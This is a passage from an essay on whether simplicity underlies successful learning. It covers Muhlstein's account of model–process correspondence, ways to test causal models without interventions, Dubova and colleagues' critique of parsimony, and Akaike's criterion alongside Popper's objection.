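*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) argues that simplicity cannot be the foundation of learning. Muhlstein attributes successful prediction to correspondence between the model and the process behind the data, which he defines as how closely the model's probabilities agree with those of the process. For a process without randomness, correspondence is the probability that the model gives to the true sequence of observations.

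His case against simplicity rests on the familiar problem that description length depends on the programming language. He argues that choosing the simplest language does not solve this problem, because every language is the simplest by its own standard.

Muhlstein gives an example in which complexity is equal but performance is not. One researcher fits a line, y = Ax + b, and another fits a parabola of fixed width, y = x² + Ax + b. Each model has two adjustable numbers and the same capacity, so the usual measures of a model's flexibility can't separate them. Which one predicts better depends on whether the data lie near a line or near such a parabola. (Description length would separate them slightly, because the parabola has an extra term.)

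Muhlstein argues that learners come to have good models because they inherit their starting assumptions. The first learner begins with an arbitrary prior, updates it on observations and passes the result to the next learner as its prior. He sees evolution, culture and science as parts of such a chain, and the choices of the people who design neural networks as its latest steps. After enough rounds, the inherited assumptions fit the world well, and whatever they favor starts to look simple. A preference for simplicity would then work because earlier experience shaped what people call simple.

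The account fits the evidence that different tasks call for different activation functions, and it explains the success of simplicity without claiming that the world is simple. But the claim that success depends on correspondence is nearly true by definition, since a model that gives the true sequence a high probability will necessarily predict it well. The account is informative mainly about where correspondence comes from, and Muhlstein offers a plausible explanation of this but no measurements. He also describes some of his results as rather informal.

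His definition is also narrower than representativeness. For example, the heater's two graphs have equal correspondence unless the observations include times when someone turned up the heater independently of the weather. A learner that only observes can reach perfect correspondence with its observations and still be wrong about causes.

### Checking a model without interventions

No amount of ordinary observation can separate models like the heater's two graphs, but several partial checks on representativeness remain.

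Changes that nobody planned can serve as interventions. One proposal is to identify the true causal model by how fast it adapts to such changes. Suppose X causes Y, and something changes how often each value of X occurs. A model that describes X first, and then how Y depends on X, has to update only its first part. A model built in the other direction generally has to update both parts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that the causal model adapts much faster when the change affects the cause. The method still requires data from after the change.

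Researchers can also test a model on other consequences of the same process. Newton's law also has to be right about moons and comets, while an ellipse fitted to the orbit of Mars implies nothing about them. Vafa and colleagues' probe similarly gives a network new tasks that depend on the same state. They acknowledge as a limitation that the probe requires a candidate process to test against. Researchers know the right candidate for orbits and board games, but they usually don't for a network trained on medical records or internet text, and a failed test might only mean that the network uses a different but equally good description.

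Researchers who look inside a network face the same difficulty, since they have to know what to look for. Vafa and colleagues add that when several descriptions of the state can be read from the same signals, this kind of test can't show which one the network uses.

A model that fails a test of this kind, by getting another consequence of the process wrong, is incomplete. Passing is weaker evidence that a model is right, because another model with different causes might have passed too.

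### The scientific value of complex models

Scientists face the same choice between prediction and representation when they decide how complex their models should be. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 article by Marina Dubova and colleagues, argues that scientists have relied too much on parsimony, the preference for simple models. Its examples of successful complex models include those that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and those that forecast the climate. The Santa Fe Institute's *A sharp look into Ockham's razor* (2025) summarizes the argument as a warning that too much parsimony leads to mistakes and missed opportunities.

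Dubova and colleagues treat parsimony as a stand-in for other qualities scientists want, such as accurate predictions, ease of interpretation, usefulness in guiding research and low cost. A simple model may have these qualities, but scientists can also check for them directly. The article concludes that complex models are sometimes essential and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

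This is a good argument against rejecting a model just because it is complex. It is weaker evidence that complex models represent the world better, because none of the four qualities is the same as matching the causal process. For example, Richens and Everitt cite 2022 research that found that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, was accurate but did not improve understanding of how proteins fold.

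The best-known statistical defense of parsimony also concerns prediction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* explains that in 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed estimating a model's accuracy on new data from its fit and its number of adjustable parameters. He proved that his formula gives unbiased estimates. An extra parameter increases the estimated accuracy only if it raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1. A defender of parsimony can therefore reply to Dubova and colleagues that preferring simplicity is more than a habit, because the formula penalizes each added parameter by a measurable amount.

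In the regression example, including x₂ raises the log-likelihood by about 0.5 + 0.005n on average, which exceeds Akaike's penalty of 1 only when n is above 100. With fewer examples, Akaike's formula usually selects the model without x₂, even though x₂ is a real cause. Leaving x₂ out is then right for prediction, but it is not evidence that x₂ has no effect.

The philosopher Karl Popper objected in 1959 to the idea that simpler equations are more likely to be true. According to the encyclopedia entry, he argued that simpler theories are often less probable than more complex ones. In the regression example, the claim that x₂ has a coefficient of exactly zero is a special case of the claim that it has some coefficient, so it cannot be more probable. A prior could favor either claim if we instead compared "exactly zero" with "anything but zero". It would take a lot of data to tell which is true,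 because with 100 examples the estimate of the coefficient is typically off by 0.1, which is as large as the coefficient itself.
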